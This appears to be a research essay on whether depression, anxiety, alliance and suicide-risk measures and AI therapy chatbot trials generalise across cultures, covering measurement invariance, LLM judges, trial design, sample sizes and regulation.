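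The same students also completed the PHQ-15, which measures bodily symptoms, and it failed the test. Fainting, a pounding heart and shortness of breath had different loadings in the two groups. The mismatch remained even after Zhou and colleagues let three of the 15 items' loadings and six of their intercepts differ between the groups. This is a problem for research on clients who express distress through the body, because the questionnaire that seems most relevant to them has the scores that are hardest to compare.

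Two studies, one of more distant groups and one of migrants, show the usual pattern. *A comparative study of anxiety symptoms in Chinese and Rwandan adolescents* tested the GAD-7 with 3,830 young people and found that the loadings matched but only some of the intercepts did. *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9* compared 1,670 Germans with 307 Turkish immigrants. Questions about sleep, appetite and loss of pleasure worked differently for the two groups, but the effect on total scores was negligible. Biased items do not always bias the total, because their biases can partly offset one another.

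Results are better where the groups have more in common. *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found no biased items in either questionnaire among 6,054 people in Britain, Ireland, Spain and Italy. Caldichoury, Morales-Asencio and colleagues (2025), in *Factorial invariance of the Spanish version of the PHQ-9*, report full invariance across 15 Latin American and Caribbean countries, with 12,124 participants. But a model's degrees of freedom depend on how many groups it compares, and those in their country analysis match six groups, not 15, so it is unclear which countries the result covers. All the participants answered in Spanish, which makes the test easier to pass than a comparison between, say, Shona and English.

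Careful translation can extend a questionnaire to languages that developers tend to ignore. For *Cultural adaptation to quechua and psychometric analysis of the patient health questionnaire*, researchers in Peru translated the PHQ-9 into three varieties of Quechua, translated it back, and revised it with experts and focus groups. They tested it on 970 adults and found it comparable across the three varieties. This result doesn't yet show that a Quechua score can be compared with a Spanish one.

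The most recent review of the GAD-7 is favourable but rests on only nine studies. Mantzari, Botella-Juan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural validity of the generalized anxiety disorder 7-item scale (GAD-7)*, read 76 studies in full and discarded 67 because they looked at only one cultural group. The remaining nine covered 11,894 people. Seven of the nine studies (78%) supported the GAD-7's validity across cultures. The reviewers' rule required 75%, so the verdict would have changed if one of those seven had been unfavourable.

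The two unfavourable studies found bias against Black participants, one in the United States and the other in South Africa. Zhou and colleagues report that in the American study, Black participants with severe symptoms scored lower than the comparison group. A chatbot that relied on the GAD-7 might be less likely to refer them. The question about "feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge" caused problems most often, in three of the five studies that examined individual items. Mantzari and colleagues judge the effect too small to cast doubt on the questionnaire as a whole.

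A questionnaire can be equally reliable in two languages and still give higher scores in one of them. Reliability measures how consistently the items go together, so a version that added 1.5 points to everyone's score would be just as reliable as one that didn't. Developers sometimes cite reliability as evidence that a questionnaire transfers, but the high reliability that *Charting the course of depression care* found for the PHQ-9 in every language group (0.82 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect) doesn't rule out such a difference.

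### A bias these tests can miss

Invariance tests find items that don't fit the pattern of the others. If shame leads people to understate every symptom in proportion to its loading, no item stands out, and the answers look exactly like those of a less depressed population.

This makes national averages hard to interpret. Riazy, Grote and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries*, analysed answers from 287,530 people to the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question about self-harm. In Iceland, 16.5% of people reported no symptoms, compared with 69.5% in Cyprus. Cypriots may be much less depressed than Icelanders, or less willing to report symptoms. Some countries used online forms and others used face-to-face interviews, which could also change what people admit.

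Researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire to separate these explanations, such as interviews by local clinicians or information about whether people are working and sleeping. A questionnaire validated in a clinic could also work differently in a chatbot app if people in one country confide in software more readily than in an interviewer.

### Do alliance scales transfer?

Trials of AI therapy systems often measure the therapeutic alliance as well as symptoms. They usually use the Working Alliance Inventory, whose short version has 12 questions about goals, tasks and the bond.

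In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts these ratings from transcripts. They trained it on 793 online sessions with 82 Chinese clients, together with experts' explanations of each rating. Its predictions correlated with the clients' own ratings at 0.52 for goals, 0.50 for tasks and 0.46 for the bond. The human counsellors' ratings of the same relationships correlated with the clients' at only 0.30, 0.30 and 0.22. Counsellors are evidently poor judges of how their clients see them, so a tool like this could be useful.

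All the data came from one Chinese platform. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the mechanisms of alliance are "largely universal", so their data support use in other contexts. They did not test that claim but plan to try the model in other languages and cultures.

The claim could be true in a broad sense, since clients everywhere probably do better with a helper they trust, but the same 12 questions may not measure that trust everywhere. The eldest son might think his father should set the goals, so a low score for agreement with the therapist would be weak evidence about their relationship. Another client might give top marks because he thinks it's rude to criticise a professional. Such differences could alter the loadings or intercepts even if alliance itself works the same way.

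Existing research can't settle whether scores on the Working Alliance Inventory mean the same thing in two cultures. *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* reports 66 studies of the inventory's measurement properties, in 23 countries and 16 languages. Only seven tested invariance, which is whether a questionnaire measures the same thing across groups or over time, and three of those compared sessions over time instead of groups of people. *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties*, which reviewed these seven, rated the methods of six as doubtful and one as inadequate.

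Researchers nevertheless keep using the inventory in new settings. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* justifies using it by citing its reliability and factor structure in psychotherapy. Applying it to software raises a separate question of conceptual equivalence, because the bond items are about whether the therapist likes and respects the client. Some people may politely answer as if a chatbot could like and respect them, and others may refuse to take the items seriously.

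### Signs of suicide risk

Risk detection is also a measurement, because a system estimates danger from what a person writes and acts when the estimate crosses a threshold. A constant bias never cancels out here, since the system compares the estimate from a single message or conversation with a fixed threshold.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites research that treated suicidal behaviour as a form of communication. The researchers interviewed people in Uganda and Norway who were hospitalised after non-fatal suicidal behaviour. A Western model sorts the communicative meanings of such behaviour into four factors, but in Uganda there were only two, one about dialogue with other people and one about dialogue with oneself.

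In invariance testing, this is a failure at the configural level. The groups differ in how the meanings fit together, so adjusting a cut-off would not make their scores comparable. The study also found similarities between the two countries, and it doesn't establish which words signal danger in Uganda. But the differences it found are a reason to test a system's risk rules locally before relying on them.

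In *When you are alone you have a narrow mind*, Knizek, Mugisha and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people in Uganda after a serious suicide attempt. Many of them cared about whether they belonged and whether they counted for anything to others. They lived in a communal setting where the natural and spiritual worlds were not sharply separate. A Western rule might overlook someone in this position, who could write about being useless to the family or shut out by it and never mention death.

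Users may also avoid being explicit about suicidal thoughts, or deny them, to protect themselves. Uganda has historically treated attempted suicide as a crime. *Using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to Assess Suicidality*, a study of young women in Kampala's slums, notes that this may add to stigma and fear of disclosure, even though the authorities rarely enforce the law.

This could affect a system's crisis rules in several ways:

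- **What triggers a check.** A rule that waits for an explicit statement may miss people who speak of shame, exclusion or being a burden. Local clinicians could identify messages that should lead the system to ask a direct, private question.
- **What counts as protection.** Many risk models treat religious faith as protective. *Suicidal behaviour across the African continent* cites interviews in Ghana in which some people had attempted suicide because they felt God had let them down.
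- **What happens next.** Where a crisis line is missing or unsafe to call, a system may need to know about a local clinic, and ask which person the user would trust to stay with them.

Explicit statements still need an immediate response in every country. Local rules should add to that minimum, though each added rule will also produce false alarms. If a system treats every mention of family shame as an emergency, users may stop mentioning it.

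There is very little evidence on how chatbots handle any of this. None of the 11 studies that Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed evaluated performance across cultures. In the largest study, three chatbots gave 9,000 answers to questions about suicide. They handled questions at the extremes of risk much as experts would, but did not reliably distinguish the levels in between. Indirect expressions of distress would probably fall in that middle range. Those models are out of date and newer ones may do better, but doing well on explicit English questions would not show that a system understands indirect expressions of distress from Kampala.

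### LLM judges and simulated clients

An LLM judge can have the same measurement problems as a questionnaire. It can score one group's conversations too high or too low (a shifted intercept), or its scores can change less with real differences in quality for that group (a weak loading).

The alliance model by Li and colleagues shows how this could happen. One client had fallen asleep and arrived ten minutes late, then apologised and thanked the counsellor for waiting. The model treated the courtesy as a sign of mutual respect and predicted a bond score of 4.25 out of 5, but the client had given 1.25. A model that mistakes politeness for warmth will make larger errors in cultures where good manners require people to hide dissatisfaction.

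If developers use the scores as rewards, a judge that scores every reply to Rwandan clients one point too low may do no damage, because training compares replies to the same message and they all lose the same point. But if the judge gives good and bad replies to those clients nearly the same score, the model learns little, and if it scores the worse replies higher, the model learns to produce them.

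The answer key can also be culturally narrow. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) has 5,188 test items taken from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks, many of them tied to the American diagnostic manual, and uses a language model to score some of the answers. Cultural questions are outside its scope. A high score therefore shows agreement with those books, even on cases where a local clinician might see the problem differently.

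A judge may also fail to recognise some symptoms. *Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Wang, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2025) found that only one of eight studies had looked at cultural and linguistic ability. Participants in that study reported that ChatGPT-3.5 did not fully understand some terms and symptoms rooted in Arabic culture. A judge with the same gap would underrate the distress in a transcript, and might then conclude that the chatbot had relieved it.

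Simulated clients can't show whether a score means the same thing in two cultures. A developer could have a model play a thousand Germans and a thousand Rwandans and fill in the PHQ-9 as each of them, then run an invariance test on the answers. The questionnaire might well pass, because one model wrote both sets of answers and may have applied the same assumptions about depression to both. The result would describe how the model answers and provide no evidence about Rwandans.

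Developers therefore need to compare a judge with human raters who know the client's culture, and report the results separately for each group. An overall figure, like the one for the judge in CCBENCH, can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a judge agrees with clinicians on 90% of 900 German transcripts and 50% of 100 Rwandan ones. Its overall agreement is 86%, so the judge looks good enough to use in both countries.

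## What would a cross-cultural trial of an AI therapy system have to show?

To show that an AI therapy system works across cultures, researchers would have to measure its effect in at least two populations and compare the results. No published trial seems to have done this with a chatbot. Most trials test one system in one country, and they use different comparison conditions, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of culture.

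### Where the existing trials took place

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials of CBT chatbots with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control conditions (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). They had no detectable effect on anxiety (0.03 standard deviations).

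Participants in the review's trials were unevenly spread across six countries, with 487 in Malawi, 394 in China, 288 in the United States and 132 in South Korea, Poland and Italy combined. The trials also differed in their chatbots, comparisons and clients, so a larger effect in Poland than in Malawi could have several explanations besides culture. Eight of the ten chatbots selected their replies from a stored set, which limits what the review can show about language models. The review also omits the Therabot trial, the best-known trial of a language-model system, although it seems to meet the review's criteria.

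The wider research on AI in mental health is also narrow. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies. Of these, 31 had first authors who worked in the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Australia or Canada, and only seven had checked for bias. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* found that 4 of 55 papers on language models in mental health care had measured an effect on treatment, and only two had included diagnosed patients.

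### Trials of language-model systems

Therabot is a language model that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States fine-tuned on dialogues based on third-wave CBT. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial with 210 American adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and free access for another four, and the rest went on a waiting list. Only seven people dropped out, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

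Over eight weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by an average of 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points on the waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) presents the Therabot result as a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but because people on the waiting list also improved, Therabot accounts for about 3.7 of the 7.9 points, which is still a useful difference.

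Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply, such as one that gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested Therabot with a team of monitors. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms. About 60% of the participants had a degree, and just over half were non-Hispanic White. The other 98 or so came from several ethnic groups, each probably too small to show whether Therabot worked equally well for its members.

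McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, compared another language-model system, Limbic Care, with digital workbooks that taught CBT. The company behind the app describes it as 2.4 times more engaging than the workbooks, but equally effective over six weeks. Therabot beat a waiting list, which is an easier comparison, so these results don't show that it is better than Limbic Care. If the two trials had taken place in different cultures, readers could easily have mistaken the effect of the different comparisons for an effect of culture.

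The same company has since shown that AI can practise CBT skilfully. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) gave 227 people live sessions with a language model alone, the same model with an added clinical reasoning layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who had led each session. Models with the added layer scored 43% higher on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale than those without it. They also outscored the human therapists, even on guided discovery, a weak point of earlier chatbots.

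Those scores measure the therapist's skill and don't show whether clients recovered. To study recovery, Rollwage and colleagues looked at 8,920 users in North America and England's National Health Service (NHS). The recovery rate was 52% among users with the most exposure to the reasoning layer and 33% among those with less. Nobody assigned users to more or less exposure, so people who were already improving may have done more of the exercises.

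*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot built on a specific therapy works better than a general one. It assigned 147 adults to three weeks of a solution-focused chatbot, ChatGPT or no treatment. Compared with no treatment, depression improved by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 with ChatGPT. In the therapy group, 39% completed all nine sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group.

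This was a pilot with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more between the two chatbots. It could have missed a modest advantage of the therapy. The researchers accepted only native English speakers who were not receiving psychiatric treatment, and recruited some of them through a wellbeing app owned by the chatbot's parent company.

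### Trials in Jordan, Israel and Malawi

The strongest result from the Middle East comes from STARS, a scripted chatbot developed by the World Health Organization (WHO) that teaches CBT techniques in ten sessions and is known in Jordan as Salam. Users choose from ready-made answers, but everyone receives essentially the same content, as *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* explains.

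*A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 344 young people in Jordan to either the STARS chatbot with five weekly support calls or enhanced usual care. After three months, anxiety had improved by 0.70 standard deviations more with STARS, and depression by 0.61 more. People with severe symptoms benefited about as much as others. According to *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress*, the trial was open to Syrian refugees, but only people aged 18 to 21 could take part.

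The weekly calls may explain part of the benefit. In an earlier trial with 60 people (*Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan*), the control group received only a web page with basic information. If usual care in the main trial was similar, the control group had neither the chatbot nor the weekly calls from a person that the STARS group received.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested Kai, an AI system that combines CBT with acceptance and commitment therapy, mindfulness and other methods. The researchers assigned 977 distressed students in Israel to Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The change in GAD-7 anxiety scores was about 2.1 points better with Kai than in either other group. Depression improved more with Kai than on the waiting list, but Kai's advantage over group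 therapy was not significant under the researchers' stricter threshold.

Average anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by 1.2 points in both the group therapy and waiting-list groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial, so outperforming it is weak evidence that Kai can match a good therapist. The researchers excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders and those already in psychotherapy, and 36% of the participants did not complete the three-month follow-up. Only 16 of the 977 participants were Muslim, so the trial can't show whether Kai suits Israel's large Muslim minority.

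The trial in Malawi shows how dropout can undermine a result. *Effectiveness of a chatbot in improving the mental wellbeing of health workers* reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,584 health workers to Vitalk, a chatbot, or to links to internet resources. Only 511, or 32%, completed the anxiety questionnaire before and after. Depression fell by 0.68 PHQ-9 points more with Vitalk, a difference too small for most people to notice. Those who dropped out may have found the chatbot useless, lost their internet connection, or recovered.

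Evidence from South Asia is at an earlier stage. *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)* (Agrawal, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in rural India of a chatbot that supports a therapy delivered by people.

### One system in two countries

Some systems have been tested in a second country, but in separate studies. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018) tested the chatbot Tess with 75 students in the United States, and *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students* (Klos, Escoredo and colleagues, 2021) piloted it in Argentina. Vitalk's Brazilian maker evaluated its chatbot on real-world data (Daley, Hungerbuehler and colleagues, 2020, *Preliminary Evaluation of the Engagement and Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot*) before the trial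 in Malawi.

STARS may soon have trials in two countries. Elrha's *Research Snapshot* (2026) says that researchers are evaluating it with young people in Lithuania, and that the WHO will release it if both trials succeed. Success in both would be good evidence that STARS helps in both countries. To show that it helps equally, the trials would also need to use the same comparison condition and provide the same amount of human support.

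Step-by-Step, an earlier WHO programme, is a digital self-help programme, not a chatbot. In Lebanon, users had 15 minutes of contact with a trained helper every week, while Syrian refugees in Egypt had to ask for help when they wanted it. The effects were smaller in Egypt, according to *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees*. The lack of weekly contact is at least as likely a reason as the country, so the two results alone don't show that the country made the difference.

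The closest thing to a proper comparison is a trial of Deprexis, a self-help website based on CBT. In *Exploring cross-cultural effectiveness of internet-based depression treatment*, Tandon, Berger and colleagues (2025) planned to recruit 240 people with mild to moderate depression in Switzerland and India. One group uses Deprexis, another uses Deprexis and an online forum, and a third waits for treatment. People with active suicidal plans, psychosis or bipolar disorder can't take part, and the Indian participants have to be fluent in English.

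The trial is probably too small to compare the two cultures. If each country supplies half of each group, only 40 Indians and 40 Swiss will use Deprexis alone. The trial could reliably detect only a difference between the countries of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is larger than the entire effect of most chatbots.

There also seems to be no published trial that randomly assigned clients to two schools of therapy delivered by the same system. Kai and Tess both combine methods, but their trials tested each combination as a whole. The Chinese system Emohaa pairs a CBT chatbot with one for expressive writing, and *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* lists a trial that compared Emohaa with a rule-based chatbot and a waiting list. That trial could show whether adding a writing exercise helps, but not whether a client would do better with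 another school of therapy.

### A design that would answer the question

Suppose a company wants to know whether its CBT chatbot works as well in Rwanda as in Germany. Researchers could randomly assign people within each country to one of three versions:

- The standard version, which differs between the countries only in language.
- A locally adapted version, developed separately for each country. Germany needs one too, or the researchers couldn't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of the country.
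- A friendly chatbot that talks about the person's day but teaches no therapy. Kabrel recommends a control of this kind because people may improve simply from expecting an impressive chatbot to help.

Each comparison would answer a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Standard version against friendly chatbot, within each country | Does the therapy add anything to conversation here? |
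| The size of that advantage in Germany against its size in Rwanda | Does the therapy work equally well in both cultures? |
| Adapted version against standard version, within each country | Does local adaptation help? |

A fourth version, such as one based on family therapy, would also test generalisation across clinical theories. Researchers would need to record beforehand which clients they expect to do better with it, such as those whose main problem is a family conflict, because the two therapies could have equal average outcomes and still suit different people.

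Symptom scores are comparable only if the questionnaire works the same way in both countries, so researchers should also ask participants about sleep, work and relationships. They should follow participants long enough to see whether any benefit lasts. Suhas BN and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials that found no substantial effect three months after treatment, and Kabrel suggests following people for at least 6 to 12 months.

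Harms deserve as much attention as benefits but have rarely received it. Im and Woo's table of studies lists no safety results for nine of the ten randomised trials. A cross-cultural trial should count people whose symptoms get clearly worse, crises the system misses, and problems its advice causes at home. The woman who turned down the job might score lower for guilt after a month of CBT but no longer be speaking to her parents.

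Even if none of 392 users suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 0.8% (3 divided by 392, a standard approximation). Among 100,000 users, that would be nearly 800 people.

The analysis also has to include people who quit. Suppose 40 of 100 users finish the course and improve by 6 points, while the other 60 quit and don't improve. Counting only the finishers gives an average improvement of 6 points, but the average across all 100 users is 2.4. Interviews with people who quit would show whether the chatbot had offended them, bored them or used up their phone data.

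Finally, the sample should resemble the people who would use the system. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a trial of Wysa with patients waiting for therapy in London. Researchers screened 2,161 people and included 76, of whom 30 were later lost. The two groups' depression scores changed by nearly the same amount, but with so few people, that result neither supports Wysa nor counts strongly against it.

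### How many people it would take

A trial that compares two equal groups needs about 31.4/*d*² people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, that is about 196 people.

A trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference between two countries' treatment effects as it needs to detect a single effect of the same size. Splitting the sample between the countries leaves half as many people to measure each effect, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

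| What the trial should detect | Size in standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| An effect in one population | 0.4 | 196 |
| A difference between the effects in two populations | 0.4 | 784 |
| A difference between the effects in two populations | 0.2 | 3,136 |

The pooled effect of CBT chatbots on depression is 0.4. A difference of 0.4 between countries could therefore mean that the chatbot works in Germany and does nothing in Rwanda. To detect an effect half as large in Rwanda as in Germany, researchers would need 3,136 people, more than twice as many as in all ten trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled.

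These figures are for a trial of two versions of the chatbot. A trial of all three needs 1,176 people for a difference of 0.4 and 4,704 for a difference of 0.2. If a fifth of participants drop out, the smaller trial has to recruit 1,470 people. If the same proportion drop out as in Malawi, it has to recruit about 3,650. Recruiting more people would not correct the bias if those who leave differ from those who stay.

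A small trial that finds no significant difference between the two countries hasn't shown that the chatbot works equally well in both. To claim that, researchers have to say in advance how much worse the chatbot could be in Rwanda and still count as good enough. If they choose a margin of 0.2, they will again need roughly 3,000 people.

### Cheaper routes

The simplest way to reduce the number of participants needed is to adjust for how depressed each person was at the start. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, this adjustment reduces the number by 36%, from 3,136 to about 2,000.

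Separate teams could also agree on one protocol and combine their data. International teams can do this, as the trials of Step-by-Step with Syrian refugees in Germany, Sweden and Egypt shared a design and procedures. Each trial is useful to its own country, and together they can answer a question that no team could afford to answer alone. An ordinary meta-analysis of finished trials is a poor substitute because the trials use different control groups. It can also mislabel those groups. Yuan and colleagues list the control group in Malawi as a waiting list, although it received links to online resources.

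A staged rollout spreads the cost over several years. The WHO spent years on field testing, then ran the small trial in Jordan and the larger trial before moving to a second country. A health service that can't offer a chatbot everywhere at once can choose at random which districts get it first and use the later ones for comparison. Such a trial usually needs more people than one that randomises individuals, because people in the same district tend to resemble each other.

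After release, a company can monitor results separately for each group of users, because an average can hide people who do not respond. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Depression fell by a large 0.93 standard deviations on average, but 57% of the users belonged to a group that did not respond. A company that looked only at the average would not know whether those people had anything in common, such as their first language.

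Harm to a small group is easy to miss in an overall rate. If 10% of a minority group get worse, compared with 5% of other users, and the minority makes up a twentieth of all users, the overall rate is 5.25%, which looks normal. The company would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to know who belongs to which group, and privacy protections can prevent that. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes a chatbot that people could use anonymously and without logging in. That probably encouraged people to try it, but it makes it hard to follow anyone over time.

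Monitoring can show that one group does worse than another, but not how much the chatbot helped either group. People on Therabot's waiting list improved by 4.2 points without the chatbot, and a company that monitored only its own users would have attributed that much improvement to the chatbot.

### When the model changes during the trial

Language models change faster than researchers can test them. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a Chinese trial published in 2026, used a version of GPT-3.5 from October 2023. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, people who reached their ChatGPT message limit moved automatically to a smaller model, so not everyone in the ChatGPT group received the same treatment.

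In a cross-cultural trial, researchers could mistake the effect of a model update for a cultural difference. If German recruitment finishes in spring and Rwandan recruitment in autumn, for example, the Rwandan participants may get a newer model. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting in both countries at the same time, so that any update reaches both groups together. They can also run a downloadable model on their own computers, where no company can replace it, but people may be using a better model by the time the results are published.

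The alternative is to test the parts of a system that stay the same after an update. Rollwage and colleagues found that their reasoning layer improved models from four companies by similar amounts, so some findings about a system may still hold when its model is replaced. A developer could repeat a fixed set of local safety tests after each update and run a new trial only if the results change noticeably. Those tests would have to include conversations from every population the system serves, since an update that improves its English replies could make its Kinyarwanda replies worse.

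### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Official rules deal with representation mostly in general terms:

- **World Health Organization.** Its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models recommends independent audits after large-scale release, with results published separately by type of user, such as by age, race or disability.
- **European Union.** The AI Act of 2024 says that data for high-risk systems must represent the people the system is for and take account of where and how they will use it. These duties will cover a chatbot only if it counts as high-risk, which many wellness products may not.
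- **United States.** A 2022 law tells sponsors of major medical device trials to set enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The duty takes effect only after the Food and Drug Administration issues final guidance.
- **United Kingdom.** The medicines regulator asks makers of digital mental health products to define whom a product is for.
- **China.** Guidelines from 2018 ask companies that submit foreign trials of a medical device to consider whether differences between populations could affect the results.

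None of these requires a company to prove that its chatbot works equally well in every culture where people use it. The WHO's recommendation comes closest, but it isn't binding. A chatbot sold for general wellbeing may also avoid medical device rules.

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association recommended against replacing standard care with generative AI chatbots, according to WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health*. Kabrel notes that the association's ethical guidance also asks for culturally responsive design, but a company could claim its design is culturally responsive without running a trial.

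Buyers can take more specific questions from the checklist in Sobowale and Humphrey's *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (2025), which includes whether a chatbot names its therapy and whether its training data represent diverse cultures. Sobowale and Humphrey applied it to four popular therapy chatbots in OpenAI's store, and all four scored zero on both topics. A zero for training data reflects a lack of disclosure, so the data might be more diverse than the score implies, but users cannot find out.

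### The cost of waiting

A trial with 3,000 people could take years, and many people have no other care. Even the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% of people with depression receive minimally adequate treatment in high-income countries, compared with 8% in poorer ones.

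Sometimes there is no time for a trial. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* reports that a chatbot called Friend began offering Ukrainians psychological first aid on the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion and has since reached more than 100,000 users. Releasing it was reasonable, partly because Friend follows a decision tree, so experts could read every line before anyone used it, which is impossible with a language model's replies.

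While a therapy chatbot awaits testing in Kigali, people there may confide in ChatGPT, which nobody has tested there either. A developer can fairly argue that the trial should therefore compare the new chatbot with a general assistant, since that is what people will use in the meantime. But this argument doesn't show that the chatbot is safer than the assistant.

Where there is no other care, it is reasonable to accept weaker evidence of benefit, since even a small improvement helps, but weaker evidence of safety is harder to justify because there may be nobody to notice when something goes wrong. Therabot's 106 users needed 28 interventions from staff. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 26,000, in a country that may have only a few dozen psychiatrists. A scripted system such as STARS, with trained helpers and a local emergency plan, is therefore a safer first step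 there than an unsupervised language model, even if the language model proves more effective as therapy.
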